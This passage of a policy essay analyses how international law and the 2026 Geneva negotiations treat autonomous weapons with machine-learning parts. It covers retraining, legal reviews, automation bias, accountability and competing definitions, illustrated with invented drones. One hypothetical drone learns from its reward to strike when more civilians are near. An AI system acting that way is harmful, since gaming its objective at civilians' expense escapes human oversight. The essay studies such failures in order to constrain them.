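Human Rights Watch says the adopted report drops the references to design and development. The organization blames Russia, the United States and others for weakening the report overall, but does not say which of them asked for this cut. The report still covers the earlier stages to some extent. In den Bosch said it contains measures to reduce risk at "various stages of the life cycle", and Armenia had noted safeguards against bias in the draft of 3 September.

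The deletion still matters because a test late in development is a poor substitute for an instruction at the start. Under the December clause, the maneuver drone's developers would have had to consider civilian harm when they wrote the reward. Without the clause, testers might discover that the drone waits for the shift change, if they happen to put civilians near the simulated radar. Correcting the behavior at that stage would require retraining the drone, and a government that urgently needed the drone might accept the behavior instead.

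Israel's argument about judgment is also hard to reconcile with the deletion. If people can exercise judgment through system design, a text on human judgment ought to cover what designers should consider. The United States gave another reason to cover this when it observed, according to the United Nations transcript, that the people who can limit a weapon's effects may not be those responsible for using it. It was arguing about the wording of one measure, but the engineer who sets a threshold is a clear example of such a person.

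A government can address this without waiting for a treaty by putting requirements into its contracts. According to a SIPRI event description published by UNODA (2026), procurement is when buyers specify how people will interact with a weapon. At that stage, they could specify who may change the threshold, or require the developer to list the places and seasons missing from the training data.

Secrecy limits what others can check. Türkiye stated on 4 September that nobody should read the report as requiring states to share source code or training data. This concern is understandable because an enemy who knew the gaps in a training set could disguise vehicles to exploit them. But a defense ministry needs that information from its own supplier, and a commander needs at least a summary of it.

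### Does the commander's decision carry the judgment?

Supporters of the American position can reply that none of this displaces the commander. Officers have always used weapons they could not have designed, and an artillery officer doesn't need to understand the chemistry of a fuse. Whatever the engineers did, a person decides to use this weapon against this kind of target in this place. The officer's judgment meets the legal requirement if that decision is reasonable, and the officer must not launch if it isn't.

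Suppose a commander sends the classifier drone to look for tanks in a farming valley. She has read a summary that reports 95% detection and 2% false alarms, and she knows it is harvest week. The developers know that they collected all their training pictures in winter and that none shows a combine harvester, but they don't know that anyone plans to fly the drone over a harvest. The network scores one large harvester at 0.95 as a tank, so the drone attacks it and kills the driver.

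No one person had both facts needed to judge this attack. The commander did exercise human judgment, but she did not know about the danger that mattered. One line in the summary, "no pictures from harvest season", would have let her choose another valley, another week or another weapon. The reply therefore works when developers pass on what they know, but it fails here because they did not.

In a harder case, the developers did include harvesters and the drone passed every test, but the network still mistakes one harvester model for a tank when its grain bin is open, and nobody knows this. The judgment can still be the commander's if she plans the attack so that the fault matters little, for example by sending the drone only where civilian vehicles have no access. In a crowded valley, she is relying entirely on the tests. If she knows she has no sound basis for estimating the harm there,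 she should not launch.

Pakistan distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, the ability to act. The commander in the farming valley took care, so she might well have met the March standard of "good faith human judgement and care". But she could not stop the drone from attacking harvesters because she did not know it would. Pakistan feared that a diligent commander would meet such a standard whatever the weapon was capable of doing.

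By September the American position was more demanding than that phrase. The United States told the group that the rules on attacks always require a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the anticipated effects and steps to limit civilian harm. How thorough these measures must be depends on what is feasible, for example in the time available. An assessment that ignored an obvious question, such as whether the developers had tested the drone among farm vehicles, would be hard to defend if there had been time to ask it.

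People may also have to keep making judgments after launch. The 1 September draft allowed indirect control if people determined from the anticipated effects that the attack would comply with the law. Israel thought this condition could require a human determination for every use. Norway thought the draft could make a single determination before activation enough, although the duty of constant care in Article 57 can require people to reassess when circumstances change. Norway told Singapore that whenever the law requires a judgment, people must be able to apply the result to the weapon, but that this did not mean constant supervision.

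Norway also wanted to restore a limit on the number of engagements before someone has to authorize more. Denmark had welcomed the limit's removal, and In den Bosch's draft treated the number as part of the scale of an operation. An explicit limit would be particularly useful for trained weapons that can fire repeatedly. If a launcher mistakes harvesters for tanks, it may repeat the mistake at every farm in the area. A pause after the first strike would not protect the driver of the first harvester, but it would give a person the chance to look at the images and stop further strikes.

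### Who is responsible afterwards?

The December draft stated that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine, and few if any delegations dispute this. This principle does not settle which person is responsible for the death of the harvester's driver. Sri Lanka pointed out that liability for war crimes depends on human intent and knowledge. The commander neither intended to attack a civilian nor knew that she would. The developers knew about the missing pictures, but not about the attack.

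The state's responsibility is clearer. Under Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts committed by members of its armed forces, so a government bound by that rule cannot escape responsibility for an unlawful attack by blaming the network. There may be no individual whom a court could convict, but that problem is not unique to machine learning. For example, the Pentagon disciplined nobody for the mistaken strike in Kabul in August 2021.

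Training makes the problem more likely to recur, because knowledge is divided among more people and every copy of the network has the same fault. But responsibility can become easier to assign after the first mistake. Once investigators have traced the strike to open grain tanks and told the units that use the drone, a commander who sends it over another harvest can no longer claim ignorance. If the ministry hides the finding, responsibility shifts to the officials who hid it. The December draft called for internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents. With trained weapons, the next commander could also learn about known faults through these mechanisms.

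### When a person approves the machine's choice

Many armies use trained models to recommend targets to people. If an officer has to approve each target before anyone attacks it, the system is not an autonomous weapon under the usual definitions. But if the officer approves nearly every recommendation, training may still have largely determined which targets the army attacks.

The best-known example is Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly listed tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suggested targets after October 2023. The Lieber Institute repeats reports that officers spent about 20 seconds on each suggestion and that about 10% of the suggestions were wrong. These figures come from press accounts based on anonymous sources, and they do not measure how far officers deferred to the software. The Israeli military has denied using AI to identify militants.

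Psychologists have measured such deference in laboratories. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor several gauges in a simulated flight task. Some students also had a computer aid that was usually right, and they knew that the gauges were always accurate and the aid was not. Students with the aid missed about 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students who had only the gauges. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

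The experiment is old, and its participants were students in a simulator, not targeting officers. But it isolates the effect well, because the correct information was always in front of them. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each recommendation would review 180 an hour. If 10% of those were wrong, and the officer accepted wrong advice as often as the students did, the officer would approve about 12 of the 18 mistakes each hour. The real number could be lower for trained staff, or higher if the officer has nothing as dependable as a gauge to check against.

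In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with advice from a person or an algorithm, a task closer to targeting. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust the algorithm, while those with a little knowledge were the most inclined to rely on it too much. That tendency leveled off among people who knew more. A short introductory course might therefore leave officers more deferential to algorithms than no course would.

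The December draft called for states to reduce automation bias (the tendency to defer to a machine) as far as possible. An army could measure this bias in its own units by including recommendations it knows are wrong in exercises and counting how many of those recommendations the officers approve. It could also have officers record what they see in a picture before they see the software's label.

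## When does retraining require a new legal review?

Retraining calls for a new legal review when it could change what a weapon attacks or how much harm its attacks are likely to cause. Existing law supports that answer but doesn't state it explicitly, because governments wrote it for weapons that stay the same after approval. In Geneva in September 2026, delegations disagreed over whether a change had to be "substantial" or "material" before a state reviewed a weapon again. Either standard is hard to apply, because nobody can tell how much a retrained network's behavior has changed without testing it. It makes sense to test every new version and have lawyers review those that might pose a new or greater risk.

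### What a weapons review examines

A weapons review is a state's legal check of a weapon before its forces use it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, obliges each party to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". The duty applies while the state is studying, developing, acquiring or adopting the weapon. Each state chooses its own review procedure.

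Reviewers ask whether a treaty bans that type of weapon, as one bans blinding lasers, and whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering. They also ask whether soldiers can direct it at a military target and limit its effects. They usually leave the commander to judge whether a particular attack is lawful. That works for a rifle, because the soldier chooses the target. The classifier drone makes part of that choice, so its reviewers also have to examine how well it distinguishes tanks from tractors, and in what conditions. They might approve it only for use over open desert.

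The United States has not joined the protocol, but it was reviewing its weapons before the protocol existed. Only a few of the protocol's parties are known to conduct reviews. According to the United Nations transcript, Ukraine said on 2 September that some states outside the protocol have effective review procedures while some parties have none. It called reviews an emerging standard of international law.

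Lawyers who review a weapon assume that it will stay the same. When they approve an artillery shell, they examine a sample, and their finding holds for every shell made to that design. For a trained weapon, the finding holds only for the set of weights they reviewed. An engineer can load new weights onto a drone through a cable in minutes without changing its wings, warhead or name.

Article 36 covers "new" weapons, so a retrained drone needs a review under it only if it counts as new. The ICRC's 2006 guide to weapons reviews counts weapons as new if a state modifies them after they have passed a review. States that conduct reviews generally accept this if the change could matter legally. Retraining can be such a change, but the treaty gives no test for recognizing one.

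### A better average and a worse result for tractors

Suppose developers retrain the classifier drone's network and compare the old and new versions on pictures of 1,000 civilian vehicles. All figures in this example are invented.

| Civilian vehicles | Number in the test | Mistaken for tanks by version 1 | Mistaken for tanks by version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 600 | 12 (2%) | 3 (0.5%) |
| Trucks | 250 | 10 (4%) | 5 (2%) |
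| Tractors | 100 | 2 (2%) | 10 (10%) |
| Buses | 50 | 1 (2%) | 1 (2%) |
| All | 1,000 | 25 (2.5%) | 19 (1.9%) |

A developer could truthfully call version 2 an improvement because its overall error rate is about a quarter lower than version 1's, but its error rate for tractors is five times as high. In a farming valley with 200 tractors, 50 cars, 40 trucks and 10 buses, version 1 would make about 7 mistakes on average and version 2 about 21. On a highway with 1,000 cars and 200 trucks, version 2 would reduce the average number of mistakes from 28 to 9.

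This can happen because the network uses the same weights for every kind of vehicle. If the new training pictures show many tanks covered in mud, training may raise the scores of muddy tracked vehicles in general, including some tractors. When an update breaks something that used to work, software engineers call the fault a "regression". In a programmed weapon, they can often predict which functions a changed line of code could affect, but retraining can change every weight at once, so they have to check everything again.

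The test also provides little evidence about buses. If version 2 had doubled the error rate for buses from 2% to 4%, it would have made only one more mistake on average among 50 buses, and testers could not have distinguished that from chance. Developers therefore need enough pictures of each important kind of civilian object, including those that are rare on the road.

Whether a change matters legally depends on where the state intends to use the weapon. A lawyer who approved version 1 for farmland would need to reconsider that approval for version 2, but a lawyer who approved version 1 only for highways might not.

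### The fight over one adjective

The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 contained a clause on this problem, separate from the clause about changes a weapon makes to its own mission parameters. It called on states to review any development or modification of an existing LAWS that would have a "significant impact" on how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. The clause does not mention software, but retraining fits its wording. The reference to effects matters for the maneuver drone because, if retraining taught it to wait for a change of shift, more people would be near the explosion even though its printed target library had not changed.

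By September 2026 the clause was paragraph 39(b), and the threshold was "substantial impact". "Should" had also become "must", but the requirement applied only "as appropriate" and in line with each state's existing obligations.

According to the United Nations transcript of the morning of 2 September, Russia wanted to delete the clause because it thought the idea of a legal review already covered modifications. Pakistan replied that the clause mattered more for autonomous systems than for any earlier weapon. That afternoon, Ukraine said that the rules for new and modified systems were different, and called the rule for modified systems an important safeguard against misuse. Switzerland and Spain also wanted to keep the clause, and Chile called it non-negotiable.

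Russia's argument would be stronger if all states read "new" as the ICRC does. But Article 36 does not mention modifications, so a government could argue that its retrained drone is the same weapon it already approved. The clause would make that harder to argue.

Most of the debate about wording was over how large a change had to be to require a new review. The United Arab Emirates defended "substantial" because it would spare states an automatic review of every minor change. New Zealand thought the word made the test circular, because a state may need to review a modification to find out whether its impact is substantial. It preferred to drop the qualifier or to cover modifications that "may affect" the weapon's functions or effects, and mentioned "material impact" as another option. Britain also proposed "material", which it said was more familiar in legal reviews. Mozambique thought "material"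 would be clearer, and Belgium and Ireland were open to it.

"Material" is the better word here, as in the clause on mission parameters, because it directs attention to decisions more than to the size of a change. Someone could call a shift from 2.5% to 1.9% insubstantial, but a fivefold increase for tractors would alter a lawyer's decision about farmland. Neither word solves New Zealand's problem, because nobody would know about the increase for tractors until someone tested version 2. States could solve it by requiring a technical test after every change, and a legal review only if the results could affect the earlier approval.

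The United States also wanted to delete or replace the clause. Under its alternative, states "should" review modifications that could make every use of a weapon unlawful, as well as those that "could substantially change the circumstances" of its lawful use. Brazil and Norway were interested. This text has two advantages for trained weapons. The word "could" lets a state act before it has measured the impact, and the reference to circumstances covers a network that has become safer on highways but more dangerous on farms. Its main weakness is that "should" makes the review a recommendation.

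Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security suggested that reviews should ensure "continued" compliance, according to the United Nations transcript. The added word makes clear that an approval can go out of date. They also proposed that states keep records, such as operational logs, that would let them reconstruct how a weapon had functioned. Without such records, reviewers could not tell whether a retrained drone behaved in combat as it had in tests.

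It is unclear whether the adopted report kept the clause, or which adjective it used. The text still included legal reviews on the last evening, when, according to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that each state would conduct the reviews in paragraph 37 in accordance with its own obligations. Human Rights Watch does not list the clause among the provisions removed from the final report, but its list may be incomplete. If the clause survived, the adjective is more likely to be "material", because the chair had replaced "substantially" with "material" in the clause on mission parameters on 3 September.

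Even with a clear threshold, a state would still need to determine which equipment it has to review. EJIL: Talk! points out that Article 36 might require review of equipment that is neither a weapon nor a means of warfare, because it could feed into an autonomous weapon's targeting. Suppose that a model in a command post outlines vehicles in drone video and sends their positions to a munition. Retraining that model may change which objects the munition attacks, even though nobody has changed the munition. The officers responsible for the munition might not hear about the update, particularly if several units share the model.

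### What the Pentagon requires after a change

The US directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, has more detailed rules, though most of them concern testing rather than law. Once a weapon has passed its first operational tests, any change requires more testing to confirm that it has not weakened critical safety features. Testers must run regression tests, with automated tools where feasible, and look for new operating states. According to the Congressional Research Service, a weapon whose operating state changes, even through machine learning, must be tested again to show that it has kept its safety features and still operates as intended.

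These rules solve New Zealand's problem by requiring tests after every change, whether or not anyone knows the change is important. How much the tests reveal depends on what the testers look for. If "critical safety features" means the arming switch and the self-destruct timer, version 2 would pass easily. It would fail the requirement to operate as intended only if the tests included enough tractors.

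Under a second rule in the 2023 version, a variant of an approved weapon can normally skip another review by senior officials. It needs a new one if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or the expected enemy countermeasures differ so much from those of the approved weapon that the risk of failure fundamentally changes. As part of that review, the officials have to confirm that a legal review has taken place. Most routine retraining would probably not meet this high threshold. A drone retrained to find trucks as well as tanks is more likely to need a new review, because its set of targets has changed.

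The rewrite ordered in June 2026 could usefully cover weekly retraining, because the 2023 rules do not define when many small changes add up to one that senior officials should see. Ten updates could each raise the error rate for tractors by one percentage point without any single update looking important.

### Weapons that learn between reviews

When a weapon is retrained at base, reviewers have a finished version to examine. A weapon that learns in use, such as the field-learning drone, may behave differently an hour after they approve it. To cover all its later behavior in one review, lawyers would have to predict what the drone might see and how each experience might change its weights, then judge whether every resulting behavior would be lawful. This is probably impossible for all but the most tightly restricted systems.

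Many lawyers favor repeated reviews after deployment. They would approve the starting version for a limited set of situations, monitor what the weapon learned, and correct or withdraw it if necessary. One objection is that Article 36 is meant to prevent unlawful use, and a later review may come too late to do so. If a drone learns on Monday to attack farm trucks and reviewers examine it on Friday, it will have operated for four days in a way nobody had reviewed.

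Repeated reviews can meet this objection if each one covers both the weapon's present behavior and whatever it could reasonably learn before the next review. If all of that would be lawful, the reviews together leave no gap. This limits how much the weapon may learn between reviews, and the limit should be stricter where learning the wrong behavior would put more civilians at risk.

A simple calculation, again with invented figures, shows how the limit works. Suppose that the drone mistakes 2% of tractors for tanks, that the reviewers would accept up to 5%, and that learning can raise the rate by at most half a percentage point a day:

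longest time between reviews = (5 − 2) ÷ 0.5 = 6 days

If reviewers can reach the unit only once every 30 days, developers have to slow the learning to a tenth of a point a day. That maximum speed is hard to guarantee. Developers can limit how far the weights move, but even a small movement might raise the score of a whole class of trucks from 0.88 to 0.91, above the drone's attack threshold of 0.9. A more direct safeguard would be to store a few thousand test pictures on the drone, run the model on them after each update, and restore the previous weights if too many civilian vehicles scored above 0.9.

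Not all learning requires a new review. A gun that learns to aim slightly ahead of a moving target is doing the same task more efficiently, and if this creates no new danger to civilians, the original approval can stand. If the gun learns to fire when civilians are closer than the first review assumed, it needs a new review, even if it now hits its target more often. The military lawyer William Boothby made a similar distinction in 2018. He thought it acceptable for a weapon to learn to recognize civilians more reliably, but not to loosen limits that people had set to reflect the law.

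The line is sensible, but a single update can fall on both sides of it by making a weapon better at recognizing some civilian vehicles and worse at recognizing others, as the tractor example shows. Reviewers would have to check each kind of object before deciding which side an update was on.

Review is also harder when many weapons learn separately. Five hundred drones running the same frozen software need one software review, but if each learns from its own flights, there may be 500 different weapons by the end of the week. Boulanin and Verbruggen have described systems that would report their own learning so that users could see when a new review might be necessary. These reports would help reviewers decide which drones to examine first, but someone would also have to check that they were complete.

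### Updating under fire

The war in Ukraine shows why armies want to retrain recognizers quickly. Since 2024, Russian crews have covered some tanks with large metal shells to protect them from drones. From above, these tanks can look more like sheds. A frozen recognizer trained on earlier pictures may miss them, so a developer has good reason to retrain it with pictures of the new shape. But the retrained network may also be more likely to mistake real sheds for tanks.

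Oleksandr Dmitriev, the founder of OCHI, a Ukrainian system that collects drone video, said in December 2024 that it had gathered two million hours of footage since 2022 and was adding five or six terabytes a day. His figures don't show how often units install new versions of their models, but the pressure to retrain continues because the models need fresh data.

Suppose developers retrain a system every week and a full legal review takes three months. By the time lawyers approved one version, the developers would have produced about a dozen newer ones. An army would have to choose between the approved version, which might no longer recognize the enemy's tanks, and a newer one that no lawyer had seen. The law sets no minimum length for a review, so a fast one can be lawful if it examines the right evidence. The reviewers would need most of that evidence before the new version arrived.

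### Three remedies

Governments could deal with these changes by freezing the weights, approving a range of permitted change in advance, or reviewing the weapon continuously.

| Remedy | What lawyers approve | What happens when the network changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing the weights | One exact version | Crews keep the old version until lawyers approve the new one | The old version goes out of date |
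| Approving a range in advance | A retraining procedure and limits on test results | Crews may load a version that stays within the limits; others need a full review | The limits protect only what the tests include |
| Continuous review | A starting version and a monitoring plan | Reviewers check results from use and can withdraw approval | They may discover a fault only after it has harmed someone |

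Freezing the weights is the easiest option to enforce. Software can calculate a digital fingerprint of the weights, and this fingerprint will almost certainly change if even one weight does. A launcher could then refuse to arm any drone whose fingerprint was not on the approved list. However, an approved version may still be unsafe. In the invented example, a commander on a highway would do more harm by keeping version 1 than by loading version 2. The fingerprint would also not detect changes in behavior that come from a drone's memory.

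The second remedy already exists in medicine. When the US Food and Drug Administration approves a medical device that uses machine learning, it can also approve a plan for future changes. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and how it will deal with the risks, and it can then make those changes without a new application. A similar plan for the classifier drone could fix the label "tank" and the attack threshold, require the network to find at least 90% of tanks, and allow it to flag no more than 3% of any kind of civilian vehicle. Version 2 would fail because it flags too many tractors. A computer could run these tests overnight, and lawyers could concentrate on the versions that fail.

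Such a plan works only if the test set is updated as the war changes. If nobody adds pictures of sheds, a network that attacks sheds will pass. Developers who test every weekly version on the same pictures may gradually fit the network to the test, so someone outside the development team should keep a separate set and replace it regularly. The plan should exclude some changes, such as adding "truck" to the labels. This raises a different legal question from recognizing tanks better, because many trucks are civilian and a military truck can look much the same.

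Of the three, only continuous review can reveal a danger that no test included. It suits a sentry gun or an air-defense battery, which survives its engagements and can keep a full record, better than an explosive drone, which may destroy the evidence along with the target. With either kind of weapon, monitoring cannot protect the first people harmed by a new fault.

For small drones, the most practical arrangement is to freeze the weights during flight and let developers retrain at base within approved limits. Reports of mistaken strikes should lead to new test images, and lawyers should review any version that exceeds the limits before a crew receives it. Continuous learning in flight is much harder to justify for a weapon that selects its own targets, because no one can test each update before the weapon uses it.

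## What definitions have been proposed for learned behavior, and would they work?

No proposed definition separates dangerous learned behavior from the rest in a way outsiders could easily check. Some researchers want a separate category for weapons that depend on machine learning. The ICRC would keep a broad definition, ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot predict, and limit what the others may attack, where and for how long. An international commission puts duties on the people who build and test military AI, and the United States would rely on existing law. Limits on use are the most promising approach for trained weapons because they restrict the harm a weapon can do even if nobody understands its neural network, though a government can ignore them.

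### A separate category for machine learning

In 2025 Simmons-Edler and colleagues, a group based mainly at Harvard, proposed a category called AI-LAWS. A system belongs to it if it meets both of these criteria:

- It needs machine learning or similar methods to function, and those methods bring risks such as misidentifying targets, drifting after deployment or performing worse in unfamiliar places.
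- At least one capability that depends on those methods contributes to decisions about lethal force, or to advice on them.

The group sees faults in the existing definitions. Critics of the American wording say it could include naval mines and heat-seeking missiles, while definitions that require superhuman learning leave out most weapons in service. The researchers regard Harpy as an older, predictable kind of weapon that earlier rules already cover. They also want to protect their own field, because governments that see civilian AI as a military asset may restrict publication and researchers' travel.

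Unlike the Geneva characterization, the category leaves out the radar-homing munition, which has no trained part, and includes a piloted drone whose software highlights tanks, because the software advises a person on the use of force. The group's examples include Lavender and Project Maven, which also support human decisions. The researchers point out that some loitering munitions can switch between attacks that a person authorizes and attacks that the software carries out, and that officers often defer to software. These are sound reasons to oversee such software, but calling it a lethal autonomous weapon would confuse negotiators who use that term for something else.

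Colijn and Podar propose a narrower rule, under which governments would regulate the classification algorithm rather than what the weapon does. They argue that an autonomous weapon can be as precise as promised only by sorting objects into categories, and that testers can't measure risks they don't know to look for. But the maneuver drone sorts its targets with a printed library, so this rule would miss the learned part that governs when it attacks. The AI-LAWS category would cover that part.

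The main difficulty with any definition based on machine learning is that training is part of a weapon's history and may leave no obvious trace in the finished product. A developer could train a network to recognize tanks, use it to generate 10,000 if–then rules that give nearly the same answers, and install only the rules on a drone. The developer could then call the drone programmed, although no person chose the rules and nobody could keep them all in mind. Conversely, an engineer who uses a standard statistical method to find the best speed threshold for a ship's gun has arguably trained the gun on data, yet the result is one number that anyone can read.

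The researchers' wording would probably exclude the gun, because its threshold poses none of the risks they list. But officials would then have to assess a weapon's risks before deciding whether it belonged to the category, and its manufacturer would have good reason to claim they were low. A manufacturer could also add a crude backup tracker and argue that the network was not necessary for the drone to function.

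Definitions based on technique also become outdated quickly. A list of methods from 2012 would probably have left out large language models, but the examples given by Simmons-Edler and colleagues include one that Scale AI has demonstrated for military command. Because they expect such changes, they propose a voluntary consortium of states that would keep revising the testing standards. Each government would test its own systems with its own staff and would not have to reveal sensitive details. The researchers suggest that the consortium could also verify compliance, but it is hard to see how if each government does its own testing.

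The category would work well as a trigger for extra testing within a defense ministry, because the ministry can find out how its contractor built a drone. It is much less useful between rival governments, because they cannot find out how each other's drones were built.

### A ban on weapons that people cannot predict

The ICRC would keep its functional definition and wants a treaty to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons. These are weapons whose users cannot "understand, predict and explain" their functioning and effects, because of the weapon's design or how people use it. Users must be able to predict the effects with reasonable certainty, which requires knowing how the sensors work, what the target profile is, and how the weapon might go wrong in the circumstances. The ICRC compares using a weapon without knowing these things to blind firing.

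A ban on drones whose behavior nobody can predict would cover such a drone whether it ran on a neural network or on 10,000 generated rules, so relabeling the software would not get around it.

How many trained weapons the ban would cover is less clear. The ICRC lists weapons that incorporate machine learning as likely examples of unpredictable weapons, but in the same paper it is especially concerned about learning that changes how a weapon functions after activation. If the ban applies only to that kind of learning, it would cover the field-learning drone but might not cover the classifier drone. If it applies to all machine learning, it could cover almost every trained autonomous weapon, since nobody can fully explain why a network gave a vehicle a score of 0.93.

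The word "functioning" matters because it could require a crew to be able to explain the classifier drone's network. A ban based only on effects would let the crew fly the drone over an empty desert without being able to explain its network, but would forbid sending it over a harvest if nobody had tested it among farm vehicles. The effects-based ban is better because people near the target suffer from a weapon's effects, however well anyone can explain its network. In another passage, the ICRC itself recommends a ban worded only in terms of effects.

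The ICRC overstates its argument about swarms. It says that people can know how a complex swarm will perform only as a set of probabilities tied to the conditions they expect, and it doubts that a commander could then anticipate the effects. But gunners also rely on probabilities. Theirs stay much the same over a town as over a test range, whereas a network's error rate can change with the season. Whether a commander can anticipate the effects depends mainly on whether the probabilities measured in testing still apply where the commander plans to use the weapon.

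According to the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), non-deterministic AI in particular makes weapons less predictable. A ban should not use the term "non-deterministic", because a frozen classifier without a memory is normally deterministic but can still unexpectedly attack a tractor.

An inspector could test indirectly whether a crew understands its drone by checking whether the crew can predict what it will do. For example, the inspector could choose 200 scenes, ask the crew to write down which vehicles the drone would attack in each, and then run the drone on them. A crew that was right about 198 scenes would understand the drone well enough for scenes of that kind. Few governments would let a foreigner run this test, because the mistakes it revealed would show an enemy how to deceive the drone. In practice, the ban would depend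 mainly on each state's own lawyers.

The campaigners Minor and Moyes (2025), in *Key comments on the current CCW GGE ‘rolling text’ on autonomous weapons*, supported the broad characterization in the Geneva draft of the time, but said it lacked a clear requirement that users adequately understand a system and its potential effects where they use it. The September 2026 report seems to partly meet this request, since its chair described a requirement that people be able to understand the anticipated effects.

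### Limits on targets, area, time and strikes

States can also limit what every autonomous weapon may do, whatever the source of its behavior. For weapons that its bans do not cover, the ICRC proposes these restrictions:

- The weapon may attack only military objectives by nature, such as tanks and radars.
- Users must limit the area, the duration and the scale of its operation, including the number of engagements.
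- Users may activate it only where no civilians or civilian objects are present.
- People must be able to supervise it and switch it off as far as feasible. Otherwise it must destroy or neutralize itself.

These limits reduce the harm a weapon can do even when nobody knows its error rate. If nobody has tested the classifier drone in a region, it might mistake anywhere from 1% to 10% of civilian vehicles there for tanks. Whatever the rate, it will make about a hundredth as many of these mistakes searching two square kilometers as it would searching 200 with the same density of traffic.

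A limit on the number of engagements depends on what counts as one weapon. If a launcher may attack only three times before a person authorizes more, an army could replace it with 300 drones that attack once each. All 300 would have the same trained network and would fail in the same situations. Negotiators could prevent this substitution by applying the limit to the whole group. The Geneva characterization supports that approach because it treats weapons and components that work together as one system.

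The usual objection to a broad definition is that it includes old air defenses. This would make little difference for ships, because their crews mostly meet the ICRC's conditions already. The rule about civilians would cause more trouble on land, because an air-defense battery that protects a city from drones has to operate where civilians are present. Read literally, the rule would forbid the battery's autonomous mode and leave the city less safe. An exception for intercepting missiles and drones would solve most of this problem.

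The ICRC also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly. In its working paper of August 2026, it proposed wording that covers weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, which echoes the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines. It also covers weapons whose target profile "otherwise represents" a person. Without that addition, an army could replace the label "soldier" with "rifle" and attack the same people. An inspector could check the classifier drone's list of labels for such substitutes. A network that turns camera images directly into steering commands has no such list, so only tests could show whether it dives at people.

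Limits on use work only if operators follow them. An operator might be able to change a search area from two square kilometers to 200 in a settings menu, and nobody outside the army would know. Flight logs could provide evidence of the change afterwards, if they survived.

A treaty can make cheating harder by tying limits to a weapon's physical parts. The ICRC cites the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which exempts certain weapons with fewer than ten submunitions, each of which must have an electronic self-destruct feature and engage a single target object. An inspector can count submunitions, and could also examine a drone's warhead and battery. Whatever its settings, a drone with one warhead and a 20-minute battery can't attack twice or search for targets for an hour.

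Even rules that are easy to check can fail when governments feel threatened. The ICRC credits the mine treaty with a vast decrease in victims, but admits that military powers have been reluctant to give up mines before their potential adversaries do. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the treaty because of the threat from Russia. Governments facing a similar threat might abandon limits on autonomous weapons when those limits are most needed.

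### Duties on design, data and testing

The Dutch government launched the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM) in 2023. Its members included Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office had handled Directive 3000.09, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has campaigned against autonomous weapons. GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025) covers military AI in general, so most of its recommendations apply whether or not a system counts as an autonomous weapon.

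The commission wants developers and militaries to keep records throughout a system's life, including its training data, configuration, software changes and outputs. It calls for data quality standards, with checks for bias and enemy manipulation. It also says that evaluation should begin at the design stage, and that systems that learn from use need more frequent testing. It wants lawyers to audit systems after deployment as well as before.

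These duties cover the choices that shape learned behavior. The commission describes "data sheets" from civilian AI, which record where a data set came from, how people labeled it and what biases it has. A good data sheet could have warned the commander in the farming valley. The commission adds that commanders would need qualified staff to explain them. For the maneuver drone, the most important thing to record would be the reward. The commission does not list rewards separately, but its call to record a model's configuration and parameters could be read to include them.

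The commission recommends procedures for AI systems to alert an operator when they encounter unexpected situations that may threaten the lives of protected people. This recommendation would help less with autonomous weapons, because a drone with a jammed radio can't alert anyone. Even if the radio works, a network that mistakes a harvester for a tank with a score of 0.95 gives no sign that anything unexpected has happened.

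Outsiders could not check compliance with most of these duties. The commission acknowledges that secrecy makes an adversary's technology harder to verify, and that full public disclosure is not possible in classified settings. A ministry could show inspectors a carefully balanced data set that its developers never used. It could reduce suspicion that it had done so by publishing digital fingerprints of the data and the weights as soon as training ended. Investigators could then confirm years later that neither had been altered, but they would probably have to repeat the training to establish that the data had produced the weights.

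Most of the duties would also be voluntary at the international level. Of the commission's five core recommendations, only the one on human control over the use of nuclear weapons calls for a legally binding agreement. The duties on testing depend on national policies, which governments can enforce through their contracts with suppliers. These duties are therefore most useful to a ministry that wants to know what it is buying, and do little to reassure rival states.

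### The four example weapons

The table applies each approach to the four example weapons. The row on unpredictable weapons assumes that the ban is based on effects.

| Approach | Radar-homing munition | Classifier drone | Maneuver drone | Field-learning drone | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning category | Outside | Inside | Inside | Inside | Whether the software contains a network, but often not how developers produced a set of rules |
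| Ban on unpredictable weapons | Usually allowed | Depends on the tests and the place | Depends on who may be near the radar | Probably banned, unless tight limits apply to its learning | Test records and the crew's predictions |
| Limits on use | Limited | Limited | Limited | Limited, but also needs a rule on changes in flight | Warhead, battery, settings and any surviving logs |
| Duties on design, data and testing | Few duties, if it counts as AI | Data, testing and records | The same, especially for the reward and simulator | The same, with more frequent testing | Whatever the government agrees to show |
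| Existing law alone | Applies | Applies | Applies | Applies | Nothing new |

The machine-learning category excludes radar-homing munitions, which can also kill civilians, such as patients in a field hospital beside a radar. Limits on the area and duration of their use would protect civilians better than any rule about software.

A limit on target types does nothing to restrict the maneuver drone, because a radar is a military objective by nature. The drone is dangerous because it waits until more people are nearby. A rule against using it where civilians are present would address this directly, as long as the crew could keep civilians out the whole time it was in use.

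Limits on targets can also fail for the drone that learns in the field. After its weights change, it can apply the label "tank" to farm trucks as well. It needs a separate rule against changes that no person has approved. Minor and Moyes counted such a rule among the core elements of meaningful control, along with limits on targets, area, duration and scale.

### The case for relying on existing law

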